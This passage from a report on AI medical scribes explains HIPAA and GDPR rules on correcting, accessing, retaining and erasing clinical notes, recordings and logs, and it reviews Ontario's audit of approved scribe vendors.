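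### Correcting a note and tracing who received it

Under HIPAA, a patient who finds "ramipril 5 mg" in the signed note can ask the practice to amend the note. The practice has 60 days to act and can extend this once by 30 days (45 CFR 164.526). It may refuse if the entry is accurate and complete, if it is outside the designated record set, or, in most cases, if another organisation created it.

If the practice agrees, it must identify the affected records and add the correction or a link to it. It must also tell people who have the wrong information and might rely on it, such as the colleague who renewed the prescription. If the practice refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the practice must attach or link to the entry. HIPAA does not require the practice to remove the original wording in either case.

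The result may depend on a recording that HIPAA doesn't require anyone to keep. If it still exists, the patient can point to the moment when they said the dose was 2.5 mg. Without it, the practice has only the patient's word against a signed note, and may sincerely conclude that the note is accurate.

Patients can also ask for an **accounting of disclosures**, a list of the times the provider shared their information with others in the past six years. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, so it would not normally show that the practice had sent the call to a scribe vendor. It must include disclosures that HIPAA did not allow, so if the Otter.ai incident had happened at a US hospital, the email to 65 people would probably belong on the list.

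The accounting also doesn't cover staff who look at the record inside the practice. In 2009 Congress told HHS to extend it to disclosures that providers make through an electronic record for treatment, payment and operations. In 2011 HHS proposed a broader rule that would have let patients request a report of everyone who had opened their electronic record. HHS never adopted that proposal, so HIPAA gives the patient in the telephone case no right to the access log.

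### The vendor's copies

A business associate agreement must require the vendor to return or destroy all protected health information when the contract ends, if feasible (45 CFR 164.504(e)(2)). If this isn't feasible, the vendor must keep protecting the information and may use it only for the purposes that prevent its return or destruction. The vendor must also ensure that its subcontractors, such as a model provider, accept the same restrictions.

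The vendor's duty under HIPAA to return or destroy patient information begins when its contract with the practice ends, not when the doctor signs the note. If a practice uses the same AI scribe for eight years, HIPAA doesn't require the vendor to delete any audio in those years. A practice that wants audio deleted after 30 days has to put that in the contract. If the practice allowed the vendor to de-identify information, the vendor can keep the de-identified version even after the practice has left.

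### A faster right of access and a delayed Security Rule

HHS published its final rule changing the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, had reported in mid-2026 that HHS expected to issue the changes in August.

*HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the rule cuts the time for answering a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15 calendar days. Providers have until 19 July 2027 to comply, so the 30-day limit still applies. Commentary from the summer is out of date on this point. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had inferred that HHS would leave the time limit unchanged because the department was planning a separate proposal on it.

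A new HIPAA rule gives patients an explicit right to receive their electronic information through a personal health app if the provider can produce it in that form, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). The rule distinguishes apps that mainly serve the patient from products that act for a care provider, such as AI scribes.

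*HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*, an article from HIPAA Path, reports that the 15-day access deadline applies even when a vendor holds the records, and that providers can still extend it once by 30 days. HIPAA Path discloses that AI wrote the article, so a practice should check both points against the rule before relying on them.

The shorter limit could determine whether a patient gets an audio recording at all. Suppose the recording is in the designated record set, the vendor deletes audio after 30 days, and the patient asks for it on day 12. Under the old limit, the practice could answer as late as day 42, after the recording had been deleted. Under the new limit, it must answer by day 27. If the patient asks on day 20, the recording could be deleted before the deadline under either limit, so the practice needs a way to make the vendor suspend deletion as soon as a request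 arrives.

The Security Rule has not changed since 2013. HHS proposed an extensive revision in January 2025, but the 2026 federal regulatory agenda moved it to "long-term actions" and postponed the expected date of final action from May 2026 to July 2027 (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that more than 100 health care organisations had asked HHS to withdraw the proposal. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts.

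One of the most useful proposals for AI scribes would require providers to obtain written verification from each vendor, at least once a year, that certain technical safeguards are in place. A practice may now have little more than the vendor's contractual promise that its servers protect the recordings. Higgins and Hafkey's list of the main proposals doesn't include a retention period for logs, so even if HHS adopts the revision, it may not settle whether logs must be kept for six years.

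### How long the GDPR lets a practice keep each item

Article 5 of the GDPR limits what data a practice can hold and for how long. **Data minimisation** means the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. **Storage limitation** means the practice may keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires, with some exceptions for archives, research and statistics. The practice must also be able to show that it complies, so it effectively needs a written retention schedule.

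The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for either the note or the recording. How long a practice can keep them depends on the purpose it has set and explained to patients. If it recorded the call only to draft the note, it has little reason to keep the audio after sign-off. If it also told patients that it keeps recordings for a short time to check and correct notes, it can justify that period. It can't claim a different purpose for the recordings after a complaint.

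Each item must also meet one of the Article 9 conditions for health data. The condition for health care usually covers the note. It requires the people handling the data, or someone responsible for their work, to be under a duty of professional secrecy. Another condition covers data needed to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. After the patient's fall, the practice could rely on this condition to keep a recording it would otherwise have deleted.

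Before it buys the scribe, the practice will often have to decide how long to keep the audio. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of data is likely to create a high risk, such as large-scale processing of health data. The assessment must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, so a hospital has to justify its retention period for audio in writing. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, suggest that one doctor's patient records don't count as large-scale processing. A doctor who practises alone may therefore not need an assessment on that ground, although the use of new technology can also point to a high risk.

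Article 28 of GDPR requires a contract under which the vendor may act only on the practice's documented instructions, needs authorisation to bring in other processors, and must help the practice answer patients' requests. When the service ends, the practice chooses whether the vendor returns or deletes the data, and the vendor must delete its remaining copies unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. HIPAA lets a vendor keep data that it cannot feasibly return or destroy, but Article 28 has no such exception.

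### National law sets the period for the medical record

The GDPR leaves retention periods for medical records to national law. In Germany, section 630f of the Civil Code requires whoever provides treatment to keep the patient's record for ten years after the treatment ends, unless another law sets a different period. If the patient in the telephone case stayed on ramipril under the same practice for eight more years, the practice could have to keep the note for 18 years.

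German law also gives the practice a strong reason to comply. If a doctor fails to record a medically necessary measure, or doesn't keep the record for the full period, a court will presume that the doctor never took the measure (section 630h), which would help the patient in a lawsuit. The code lists what belongs in the record, including the patient's history, examinations, findings, treatments and their effects. This list covers dizziness that might be a side effect of ramipril but doesn't include audio recordings.

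French hospitals generally have to keep a patient's file for 20 years after the last stay or outpatient visit. If this period would end before the patient's 28th birthday, they keep the file until then. A French hospital could therefore lawfully keep the same note twice as long as a German practice could, although the GDPR applies to both.

### Can a patient have a signed note erased?

Article 17 of the GDPR, the "right to be forgotten," has two stages, and a request to erase a signed clinical note usually fails at both. Patients and software vendors sometimes wrongly assume that the article lets a patient have any record deleted on request.

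The patient first needs a ground for erasure. The most relevant grounds are that the practice no longer needs the data, that the patient has withdrawn the consent on which the processing relied, and that the practice handled the data unlawfully. The first ground does not apply while the practice is still treating the patient, because it still needs the note. Withdrawing consent rarely helps, because care providers seldom rely on consent to process the medical record.

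Even if the patient has a ground, Article 17(3) lists exceptions. The right doesn't apply where the practice needs the data:

- to comply with a legal obligation, such as Germany's ten-year rule
- for reasons of public interest in public health, including certain processing for health care
- to establish, exercise or defend legal claims

A legal obligation to keep a record is the strongest basis for refusing to delete it. The public health exception may not cover every ordinary visit note, because its wording combines public health with the conditions for care, though many summaries treat it as covering all health care. A practice with a statutory retention period doesn't need to resolve this, because it can rely on the legal obligation.

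The exception for legal claims is the easiest to apply too broadly. In Germany, a claim for bodily injury can in some cases arise up to 30 years after the event, and some hospitals keep records for that long. A practice can clearly rely on the exception when a dispute is under way. It has a weaker case for keeping every patient's recording for 30 years because one of them might sue, since the same reasoning would justify keeping almost any data indefinitely.

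Erasure requests can succeed in other situations. If a receptionist pastes the ramipril note into the wrong patient's file, that patient can have it removed. Once the retention period ends, the practice should delete the note or explain why it still needs it. The recording is much easier to erase than the note, because usually no law requires the practice to keep it. If the practice relied on the patient's consent to record and the patient withdraws that consent, the practice must normally delete the recording unless it needs it for a legal claim.

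A patient may instead want the practice to keep the recording. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a patient who needs the recording for a legal claim can require the practice to keep it even when the practice no longer needs it. The patient has to ask before the deletion date, and many patients won't know that the recording exists or when the vendor will delete it.

The appropriate right for the wrong dose is correction under Article 16 of the GDPR, which entitles the patient to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. The patient could therefore have the dose corrected and the missing mention of dizziness added. In Germany, the practice must keep the original content recognisable and show when it made the change, so the corrected note would read 2.5 mg and a reader could still find the earlier 5 mg.

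Keeping the wrong figure need not breach the duty to hold accurate data, as long as nobody could mistake it for the current dose. In *Nowak* (C-434/16), a 2017 case about an examination script, the EU Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. Wrong answers in a script accurately record what the candidate knew, so the candidate can't use the right to correction to change them. By the same reasoning, the old version of the note accurately shows what the colleague read before renewing the prescription.

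### Access to recordings and medical files

Article 15 of the GDPR gives patients a right of access to all personal data about them that the practice or its vendor holds, subject to the rights of other people. The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's designated record set, so the recording, transcript and unsigned draft are generally covered if they exist when the patient asks. The practice has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests.

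The Court of Justice interpreted this right generously in *FT v DW* (C-307/22). A German patient who suspected a dentist of making mistakes asked for a free copy of the dental record. The dentist wanted payment, which German law allowed. In October 2023 the Court ruled that the first copy must be free and that patients need not give a reason, even if they want the record to prepare a claim. Patients must receive complete copies of documents when these are necessary to understand the data. A patient who broke a wrist after the ramipril error could therefore ask for the whole note, even if the practice expected a lawsuit.

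### Logs are personal data too

A log entry showing that a doctor opened the ramipril draft at 14:15 is personal data about both the patient and the doctor. The GDPR's limits on storage therefore apply to logs as well as to notes, and both people have rights over the entry.

The Court of Justice considered a conflict between such rights in *Pankki S* (C-579/21). A man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in 2013. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who they were, exactly when they had looked and why. The bank refused to name them because their identities were also personal data.

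In June 2023 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. He was not entitled to the names of employees who had acted under the bank's authority and instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively and the bank took the employees' rights into account. The Court added that it made no difference that the organisation was a bank or that he had also worked there.

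In the telephone case, the patient could therefore ask when staff opened the note and for what purpose. The prescription should name the colleague who renewed it, so that name is probably not secret. A receptionist who read the note out of curiosity would be a harder case, because the ruling protects staff who follow instructions and the patient may need the receptionist's name to make a complaint.

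From March 2029, the European Health Data Space regulation will let patients see who has accessed their electronic health data, initially for categories such as patient summaries and prescriptions. This information must remain available for at least three years after each access. National law can limit this right in exceptional circumstances, for example to protect a health professional.

### How long to keep logs in the EU

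The AI Act's six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems is much shorter than that. Six months would have been long enough to investigate the patient's fall three weeks after the call, but not to answer a lawsuit two years later.

The minimum doesn't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new dates. Systems that are high-risk because of their field of use have until 2 December 2027. Those that are high-risk under existing product law have until 2 August 2028, and these would include an AI scribe that counts as a higher-risk medical device. In the first group, a system already on the market by the deadline is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which could matter for public hospitals.

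Until then, storage limitation is the main constraint on how long a European practice keeps its logs. In 2021 the French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended that organisations generally keep logs of user activity for six months to a year, and longer where they can show a particular need. A US hospital that keeps every log for six years as a precaution would have to justify that period if it opened a clinic in Paris. A law that requires longer storage takes priority over the recommendation, so from 2029 the three-year rule should override it for access information.

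### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus on AI also allows more AI developers to use data that the GDPR treats as sensitive to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. A scribe vendor might, for example, test whether its speech recognition makes more mistakes with patients of a particular ethnic background. Orrick lists timely deletion among the safeguards, so the change doesn't permit the vendor to build a permanent archive of consultations.

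In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed amending the GDPR itself. As drafted, the proposal would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Practices might use this against patients who want their records in order to sue, which would weaken the ruling in the dentist's case. The proposal would also add a limited exception for health data that remain in the data used to develop or run an AI system. It leaves storage limitation and the right to erasure unchanged, so a signed note would be no easier to erase than it is now.

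### The two laws compared

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep | No period for medical records, which state law and payers supply; six years for compliance documents, but probably not for raw logs | No fixed period; national law sets one for medical records, such as ten years in Germany |
| Duty to delete | No general duty, and no right to erasure | Once the purpose no longer requires the data; patients can ask earlier, but usually not for a signed note |
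| Patient access | Designated record set, within 30 days, or 15 calendar days from 19 July 2027; no right to the access log | All personal data, including audio that still exists, usually within a month; dates and purposes of access, but not always names |
| Correction | The practice adds the correction or a statement of disagreement to the entry | The practice corrects or completes the data; national law may require the original to stay visible |
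| Vendor obligations | Return or destroy data when the contract ends, if feasible; earlier deletion only if the contract requires it | Follow the practice's instructions throughout; return or delete data when the service ends, unless the law requires storage |

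## Keeping evidence while deleting sensitive data

A provenance link is only as useful as the source it points to. The potassium value links to a laboratory result, which stays on file for years and contains little besides the number. The ramipril dose links to a telephone call, and the best evidence of that call is a recording of the patient's voice, which also contains everything else the patient said. Once the vendor deletes the recording, nobody can check whether the software transcribed the dose correctly.

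Every recording is a privacy risk for as long as it exists, because an intruder could take it. Perhaps only a handful of a doctor's recordings will ever help settle a dispute, and nobody knows which ones when they are made. Suppose a doctor records 20 consultations a day on 220 days a year. If the vendor deletes audio after 30 days, it holds about 360 of that doctor's recordings at any time. That number rises to about 1,080 if it deletes them after 90 days, and to 8,800 if it deletes them after two years.

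### The case for early deletion

Recordings contain things that a doctor would leave out of a note. Huang and colleagues point out that scribes capture asides and details about relatives and friends who never agreed to a recording. Mental health visits are especially sensitive. LAist quotes Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, warning that "a record of someone's lowest moments can be used against them", for example in a custody or immigration case.

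Removing names does not make a voice recording anonymous. Atiku quotes Ontario's privacy commissioner, who considers that voice recordings may be "virtually impossible to de-identify" because speaker recognition can infer who is talking. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* that under the GDPR a voice is biometric data only if someone processes it to identify the speaker, which ordinary transcription does not do. Even if a hospital only transcribes the audio, the recording is still health data, and a thief could use it to identify the speaker.

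Lawyers and insurers worry more about lawsuits. In US litigation, each side must hand over relevant material during discovery. *Always On*, from the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, warns that patients' lawyers already request the metadata in electronic records and that stored audio could cause doctors even more trouble. Goodwin's *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that transcripts give lawyers more material to review. James Flynn, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, argues that "excess AI artifacts muddy" the narrative in the clinical note.

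Early deletion also supports the argument that a recording is only a drafting aid. In the Washington case *Raphael v. Mantei*, a patient wanted the ambient recording of a remote visit at which her doctor withdrew from her care. The AMA and two state associations argued that such recordings are temporary tools, like dictation, and contain no professional judgement. The court agreed that the recording was exempt under a state law covering information held solely for purposes such as administration or quality assurance. Other courts need not follow this trial court's decision.

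### The case for keeping recordings and transcripts

In December 2025, Goodman and Morgan argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for keeping transcripts. According to a patient support group's summary, IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), they believe most US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly for fear of malpractice suits. Their estimate comes from conversations with colleagues and professional networks, because institutions rarely publish their policies.

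They mainly argue that nobody can measure a scribe's errors without the transcript. In their invented example, a patient describes back pain "like fire across the side" that hurts to touch but does not get worse with movement. The note records only musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy, although the patient's words could suggest shingles without a rash. If the clinic deletes the transcript, a later doctor cannot notice the omission. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* also argues for preserving patients' words, because a written account in their own voice is harder to ignore. It concedes that this conflicts with storage limitation and that a transcript may contradict the note.

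A transcript can also protect the doctor. Misrai and colleagues argue that, in a lawsuit, it may show that the doctor's reasoning followed the guidelines, though they accept that it won't help in every dispute. McDermott's *All about AI scribes* mentions hospitals that might keep recordings as evidence of a patient's aggressive behaviour.

If a clinic deletes its recording of a visit, a patient's phone recording may still turn up in court, and the clinic would have no copy of its own to compare with it. Some providers restrict patient recordings. UCSF Health, for example, generally does not permit them and permanently deletes its own recordings within 30 days, so after a month neither side may have one.

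Fear of lawsuits is the weakest reason to delete recordings. A recording mainly hurts the clinic when it contradicts the note, which is also when the patient most needs it. Goodman and Morgan suggest legal protections that would keep transcripts out of malpractice cases. These would remove this motive for deletion, but they would also prevent an injured patient from using the evidence. The privacy reasons are much stronger because they apply even if every note is correct. Together, these arguments favour keeping recordings long enough for people to discover errors, but not indefinitely.

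### What vendors and health systems do

Published retention periods for audio range from minutes to three months. EverHealth, a vendor, deletes the audio as soon as the clinician finalises the note. UChicago Medicine promises in *AI in the exam room* to delete it within a week, often on the same day, with "no long-term archives". UCLA Health keeps files for 14 days, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. Thirty days is common, and is the period given in UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology*, UCHealth's *Automated appointment notes from your provider* and CPCMG's *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)*. CPCMG, a medical group, also refuses to give patients copies because recordings may include other people and transcripts may contain errors.

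Official guidance is similar. Atiku found that Manitoba tells clinics to set retention to 30 days, and that NHS Scotland wants automatic deletion unless legal or operational reasons require retention.

In the telephone case, the colleague renews the prescription three weeks after the call. Under the shorter retention policies, the audio would already be gone, and under a 30-day policy the clinic would have about nine days to save it. If deletion instead depends on the doctor signing the draft, and the doctor never signs, the vendor may never delete the audio. McDermott warns that doctors who put off their notes also increase the risk that the recording or transcript becomes part of the designated record set by default.

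Clinicians cannot always use the files that a vendor keeps. Microsoft retains audio and transcripts from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days. *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* gives the same period but also states that audio is not retained after processing, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. In either case, nurses cannot play the recording back. A buyer who sees "90 days" in a contract could wrongly assume that a doctor can replay the recording on day 60 to check a disputed dose.

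### Keeping references or selected passages

A log can store a reference to the transcript instead of a copy. In the Bern pilot, Noori and colleagues stored pointers to cells in the hospital's database. They also recommend content-addressed references. Software calculates these from the file itself, so a corrected medication list would no longer match the original reference.

A reference to a deleted recording shows only that the recording once existed. Noori and colleagues suggest that keeping AI outputs in the patient's record, with only pointers to them in the log, would place the log outside HIPAA's designated record set. This holds only while nobody uses the log to make decisions about a patient's care.

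Another option is to delete the recording and keep only the transcript passages that support signed statements. A few lines about medicines reveal far less than a whole conversation. In its simplest form, though, this destroys the evidence of the worst errors:

- No sentence in the note mentions the dizziness, so the software would delete the passage in which the patient reported it.
- If the model copied 5 mg from an old medication list, the note's link leads to that list. The patient's "two and a half" supports no signed statement and would disappear too.
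- If the patient corrected themselves, a short extract might keep only the first dose.

A better rule is to keep in full every exchange about medicines, allergies, symptoms and consent, even if the note doesn't use it. Software would still have to find these exchanges and could miss some. The extracts would also repeat any mistakes in the transcript, and checking for those requires the audio.

### Pseudonyms, encryption keys and tiers

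Pseudonymised logs replace the patient's name and number with a code, and the hospital separately keeps the list that links codes to patients. The hospital can still find a particular patient's call, so the GDPR still treats the log as personal data. Permanent de-identification removes the link to the patient. Goodman and Morgan suggest this for research, but it would be useless in the ramipril dispute because nobody could find the right call.

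Misrai and colleagues propose deleting the audio after a short period and keeping pseudonymised transcripts for clinical audit, which compares consultations with guidelines. Keeping transcripts is a sensible way to study whether a model often gets doses wrong, but even a pseudonymised transcript can identify someone through an unusual job or illness. The researchers also want these audits kept separate from staff discipline, since doctors who expect scrutiny may tailor what they say to the transcript.

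If the software encrypts each recording with its own key, a clinic can make a recording unreadable without finding every copy. The vendor stores the encrypted file, and the clinic stores the key. When the retention period ends, the clinic destroys the key, which also makes any copies on the vendor's backup servers unreadable. To preserve a single recording for a dispute, the clinic keeps its key.

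Destroying the encryption key fails to erase the recording if anyone has another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the audio. The vendor is a weak point because its software must decrypt the audio to transcribe it. The transcript needs its own protection. The GDPR does not mention key destruction, so a hospital relying on this method would have to be able to show that nobody could reasonably recover the recording. Deleting the key by accident would also destroy evidence.

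**Tiered retention** keeps detailed material briefly and summaries for longer. Noori and colleagues propose it for MedLog, with full logging during pilots and after updates, then detailed logging of only a sample or of risky cases. They leave the retention periods to each institution. For the telephone call, the short tier might hold the instructions to the model and the passages it retrieved, and the long tier might hold the model version, the times and the references.

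Two years later, the long tier would still show every note that model M-7 drafted, but not what this patient said. A tiered system therefore needs a way to move the details of a disputed call into longer storage. A correction request or an injury report should trigger that move automatically, because staff may not think of the log until after its details have expired.

### What a hash can prove after deletion

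A clinic can delete a recording and keep its hash, a short fingerprint of the file that is also used to protect audit logs. If a copy of the recording later turns up on a backup server, the clinic can compare that copy's hash with the one it kept. A match shows that the copy is identical to the original file. To show that the hash dates from the day of the call, the clinic also needs a signed and dated copy of the hash.

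What the patient said can't be recovered from a hash of the recording, because a SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes, while ten minutes of audio usually takes up several million. If no copy of the recording survives, the hash can't show whether the dose was 2.5 mg or 5 mg. Nor can it verify a recording the patient made on a phone, which is a different file with a different hash. Converting the original to another audio format also changes the hash, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

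Someone who has a plain hash of a short text may be able to recover the text by guessing. Ramipril, for example, commonly comes in doses of 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 mg, so anyone with a plain hash of "ramipril 2.5 mg" could hash all four possibilities and see which one matches. Software should therefore hash the whole file, or add a long secret random number to a short passage before hashing it.

Hashes work best when the clinic also keeps selected passages of the transcript. If the vendor signs a protected hash of each passage on the day of the call, the clinic can later prove that nobody has edited the passages it kept, although they could still contain speech recognition errors.

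### A retention schedule for the telephone call

The schedule below covers the same hypothetical call at a clinic in New York and at a hospital in Germany. In this example, the German hospital relies on consent for the recording but not for the note. "Law" marks a period or duty set by law, and "judgement" marks a choice that another careful organisation could make differently.

A **legal hold** is an instruction to suspend routine deletion of relevant material because of an actual or expected dispute. It overrides the deletion dates.

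| Record | Purpose | Clinic in New York: delete | Hospital in Germany: delete | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Check what the patient said | 90 days after the call (judgement) | 30 days after the call (judgement); sooner if the patient withdraws consent (law) | It is the most sensitive item, but the patient needs time to read the note |
| Transcript | Check the note and find omissions | 90 days after the call (judgement) | 90 days after the call (judgement) | It contains the whole conversation, but not the voice |
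| First draft | Show whether the software or the doctor introduced an error | 3 years after signature (judgement) | 4 years after signature (judgement) | Faults in a model, and claims, can emerge late |
| Edit history | Show who changed what | Changes before signature: with the first draft. Later changes: with the report (judgement) | Changes before signature: with the first draft (judgement). Later changes: with the report (law) | Readers need to know what earlier readers saw |
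| Signed report | Care, payment and evidence | After at least 6 years (law) | 10 years after treatment ends (law) | Statutory period |
| Provenance record, with selected passages | Trace statements to their sources | With the report (judgement) | With the report (judgement) | The report is hard to check without it |
| AI event record | Find the model's role and other affected notes | Details after 90 days, summary after 3 years (judgement) | Details after 6 months, summary after 4 years (judgement) | The details reveal more about the patient |
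| Access log | Show who opened which record | 6 years after each entry (judgement) | 3 years after each entry (judgement; law for some data from March 2029) | Regulators and patients may ask about past access |
| Consent record | Show that the recording was lawful | With the report (judgement) | With the report (judgement) | The selected passages come from the recording |

The audio retention periods start at the call, so leaving a draft unsigned can't extend them. The AI event record refers to the transcript instead of copying it, since a copy would remain after the transcript was deleted. The six-month retention period for the German details matches the AI Act's future minimum for high-risk systems.

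New York patients generally have two and a half years to sue for malpractice. The ordinary German period is three years, counted from the end of the year in which the patient learns of the claim. Both periods can end later in some cases. Under the GDPR, the possibility of a lawsuit is by itself a weak reason to keep every first draft for four years. A better reason is that the hospital may discover a fault in M-7 long after the call, and the draft adds little sensitive information to the report, which the hospital must keep anyway.

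### The patient disputes the dose after 60 days

Suppose the patient never fell and reads the note on 10 May. Either organisation can correct the current dose without the recording, because a doctor can call the pharmacy or ask the patient to read out the label on the packet. The recording matters for finding out how the error arose and whether it might affect other patients.

The New York clinic can still check the audio if its vendor lets staff play it. A doctor hears "two and a half", compares this with the transcript and finds the faulty step. The clinic should then suspend the deletion scheduled for 9 June. Using the recording this way also strengthens the patient's claim to a copy.

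The German hospital deleted its audio on 10 April but still has the transcript, which supports the patient's account. However, the speech recognition may have transcribed the dose wrongly, and without the audio the hospital can't tell whether the software or the patient made the mistake. Keeping the audio for 90 days would solve this, but the hospital would hold about three times as many recordings. It could reduce the problem without keeping more recordings by showing patients their medicines list within days of the call and asking them to correct it while the audio still exists.

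### A lawsuit arrives after two years

Suppose the patient did fall. Which evidence survives depends mostly on what the organisation did in the first weeks. If it learned in early April that a wrong dose might have caused the injury, it should have expected a claim and placed a hold on all nine records. With that hold, the audio would still exist in both countries, even though the normal retention periods ended long ago.

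A litigation hold has to cover the vendor, which usually has the audio. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) advises organisations to match the retention and deletion terms in vendor contracts to their litigation-hold procedures. An email telling clinic staff not to delete anything won't preserve the file if the vendor's server automatically erases it on day 90. NJBIZ's *AI meeting transcripts pose new litigation discovery risks* makes the same point about businesses whose hold procedures cover email but overlook AI transcripts.

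US federal courts can act against a party that should have preserved electronic evidence but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, if the evidence can't be replaced. They can impose the most severe measures, such as telling jurors to assume that a lost recording was unfavourable, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Most malpractice suits go to state courts, which have their own rules. Routine deletion before anyone could expect a claim is much easier to defend than deletion after a patient reports an injury.

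If nobody told the clinic about the fall, the audio and full transcript will have been deleted. The first draft shows that the note said 5 mg before the doctor opened it, and the edit history shows that the doctor changed nothing. The access log shows that the doctor signed the note one minute after opening it. A passage kept from the transcript may include the patient saying "two and a half".

Keeping logs longer than recordings can disadvantage the doctor. The logs of a hurried signature are kept for years, while a recording that might explain the error is deleted after 90 days. If the speech recognition misheard the dose as 5 mg, the saved transcript passage seems to support the note, but nobody can check it against the patient's voice after the recording is deleted. Without the selected passages, the clinic could prove that the doctor approved 5 mg but not what the patient had said.

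### The patient asks for erasure

Suppose instead that the patient asks on 31 March, 20 days after the call, to have everything deleted. The New York clinic must keep the signed report, and it may refuse to delete the rest because HIPAA gives no right to erasure. It could still agree to delete the audio and transcript early if no hold applies and the patient has not also asked for copies.

The German hospital must keep the report too. Once the patient withdraws consent to the recording, the hospital and its vendor should normally delete the audio and the full transcript. It is less clear whether they should delete the selected passages. Withdrawal does not make the earlier use of the recording unlawful, and the hospital must document the patient's history, but that duty does not clearly extend to the patient's exact words. The cautious course is to check the note against the passages, correct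 any errors, and then delete the passages. The hospital should keep the consent record because it may later have to prove that it recorded the call lawfully.

Before deleting a recording, staff should tell the patient that it is the best evidence of the dose they gave and that they may need it later, for example after a fall. If the patient still wants it deleted, the provenance record should keep a short entry with the date and reason, such as "audio deleted on 31 March at the patient's request". Without this entry, a later investigator could mistake a lawful deletion for an attempt to hide the error.

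## What should be shown before a system is used

A clinic can keep only the evidence that its software produces. If an AI scribe never stores its first draft, that draft will be unavailable after an injury, whatever the clinic's retention schedule. Buyers therefore need to check the safeguards before they sign a contract, using evidence beyond the vendor's assurances. Ontario's selection of AI scribes for its doctors is a well-documented example of how such a check can go wrong.

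### Ontario's 20 approved scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, runs a list of approved AI scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners and other health professionals. They may also buy unlisted products. The list took effect in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency chose the list's 20 vendors.

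Each bidder received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and sent back the notes its software had written. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then assessed the notes. All 20 of the products that Supply Ontario went on to approve had made mistakes:

- Nine fabricated information, such as "no masses found" or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
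- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of these did so in both.

These products could still win approval because accuracy hardly affected the score.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, without bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
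| Security controls | 63 | 12% | 45 |
| Risk and privacy assessments, outside security audit | 30 | 6% | 10 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Contract terms, note formats, training and price | 128 | 24% | 113 |
| Total | 530 | | 405 |

The pass mark was 371, and no criterion had a minimum of its own. A bidder with nothing for accuracy, bias or security controls could therefore still reach

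530 − 20 − 10 − 63 = 437

If it had also lost the 30 points for assessments and audits, it would still have passed comfortably with 407. A vendor with full marks for everything except its presence in Ontario would have scored 371, and losing one more point would have ruled it out.

Supply Ontario disagreed with the recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight. It had required vendors to declare before the scoring that they met certain mandatory requirements, and it considers the two stages together appropriate. But the declarations were self-reported, and 11 of the 20 vendors supplied no outside security audit or certificate. Five supplied no threat and privacy assessments. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that this reliance on self-reporting matters more than the widely reported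 hallucinations. They add that journalists have since found that one approved vendor used testimonials from doctors who do not exist.

Even the accuracy test relied on trusting the vendors, who produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General points out that a vendor could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a product makes a mistake in half of its attempts, the chance of at least one error-free note in five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. There is no evidence that any vendor selected results this way, but live demonstrations would have prevented it. Supply Ontario has agreed to consider them in future.

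The Auditor General also wants vendors to build in a control that requires users to attest that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to explore with vendors whether this is feasible in future purchases. It committed more firmly to setting minimum scores for future AI systems, which would close the loophole in the calculation above.

The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had arisen in testing and that this was "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He is right, and the audit does not show that any patient was harmed. However, such a test is meant to predict what will happen in use, and Supply Ontario approved the products after its evaluators had noted the errors. The reply would be more convincing if vendors had had to fix the errors and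 pass a second test, but no such step appears in the audit.

### Safety cases in England

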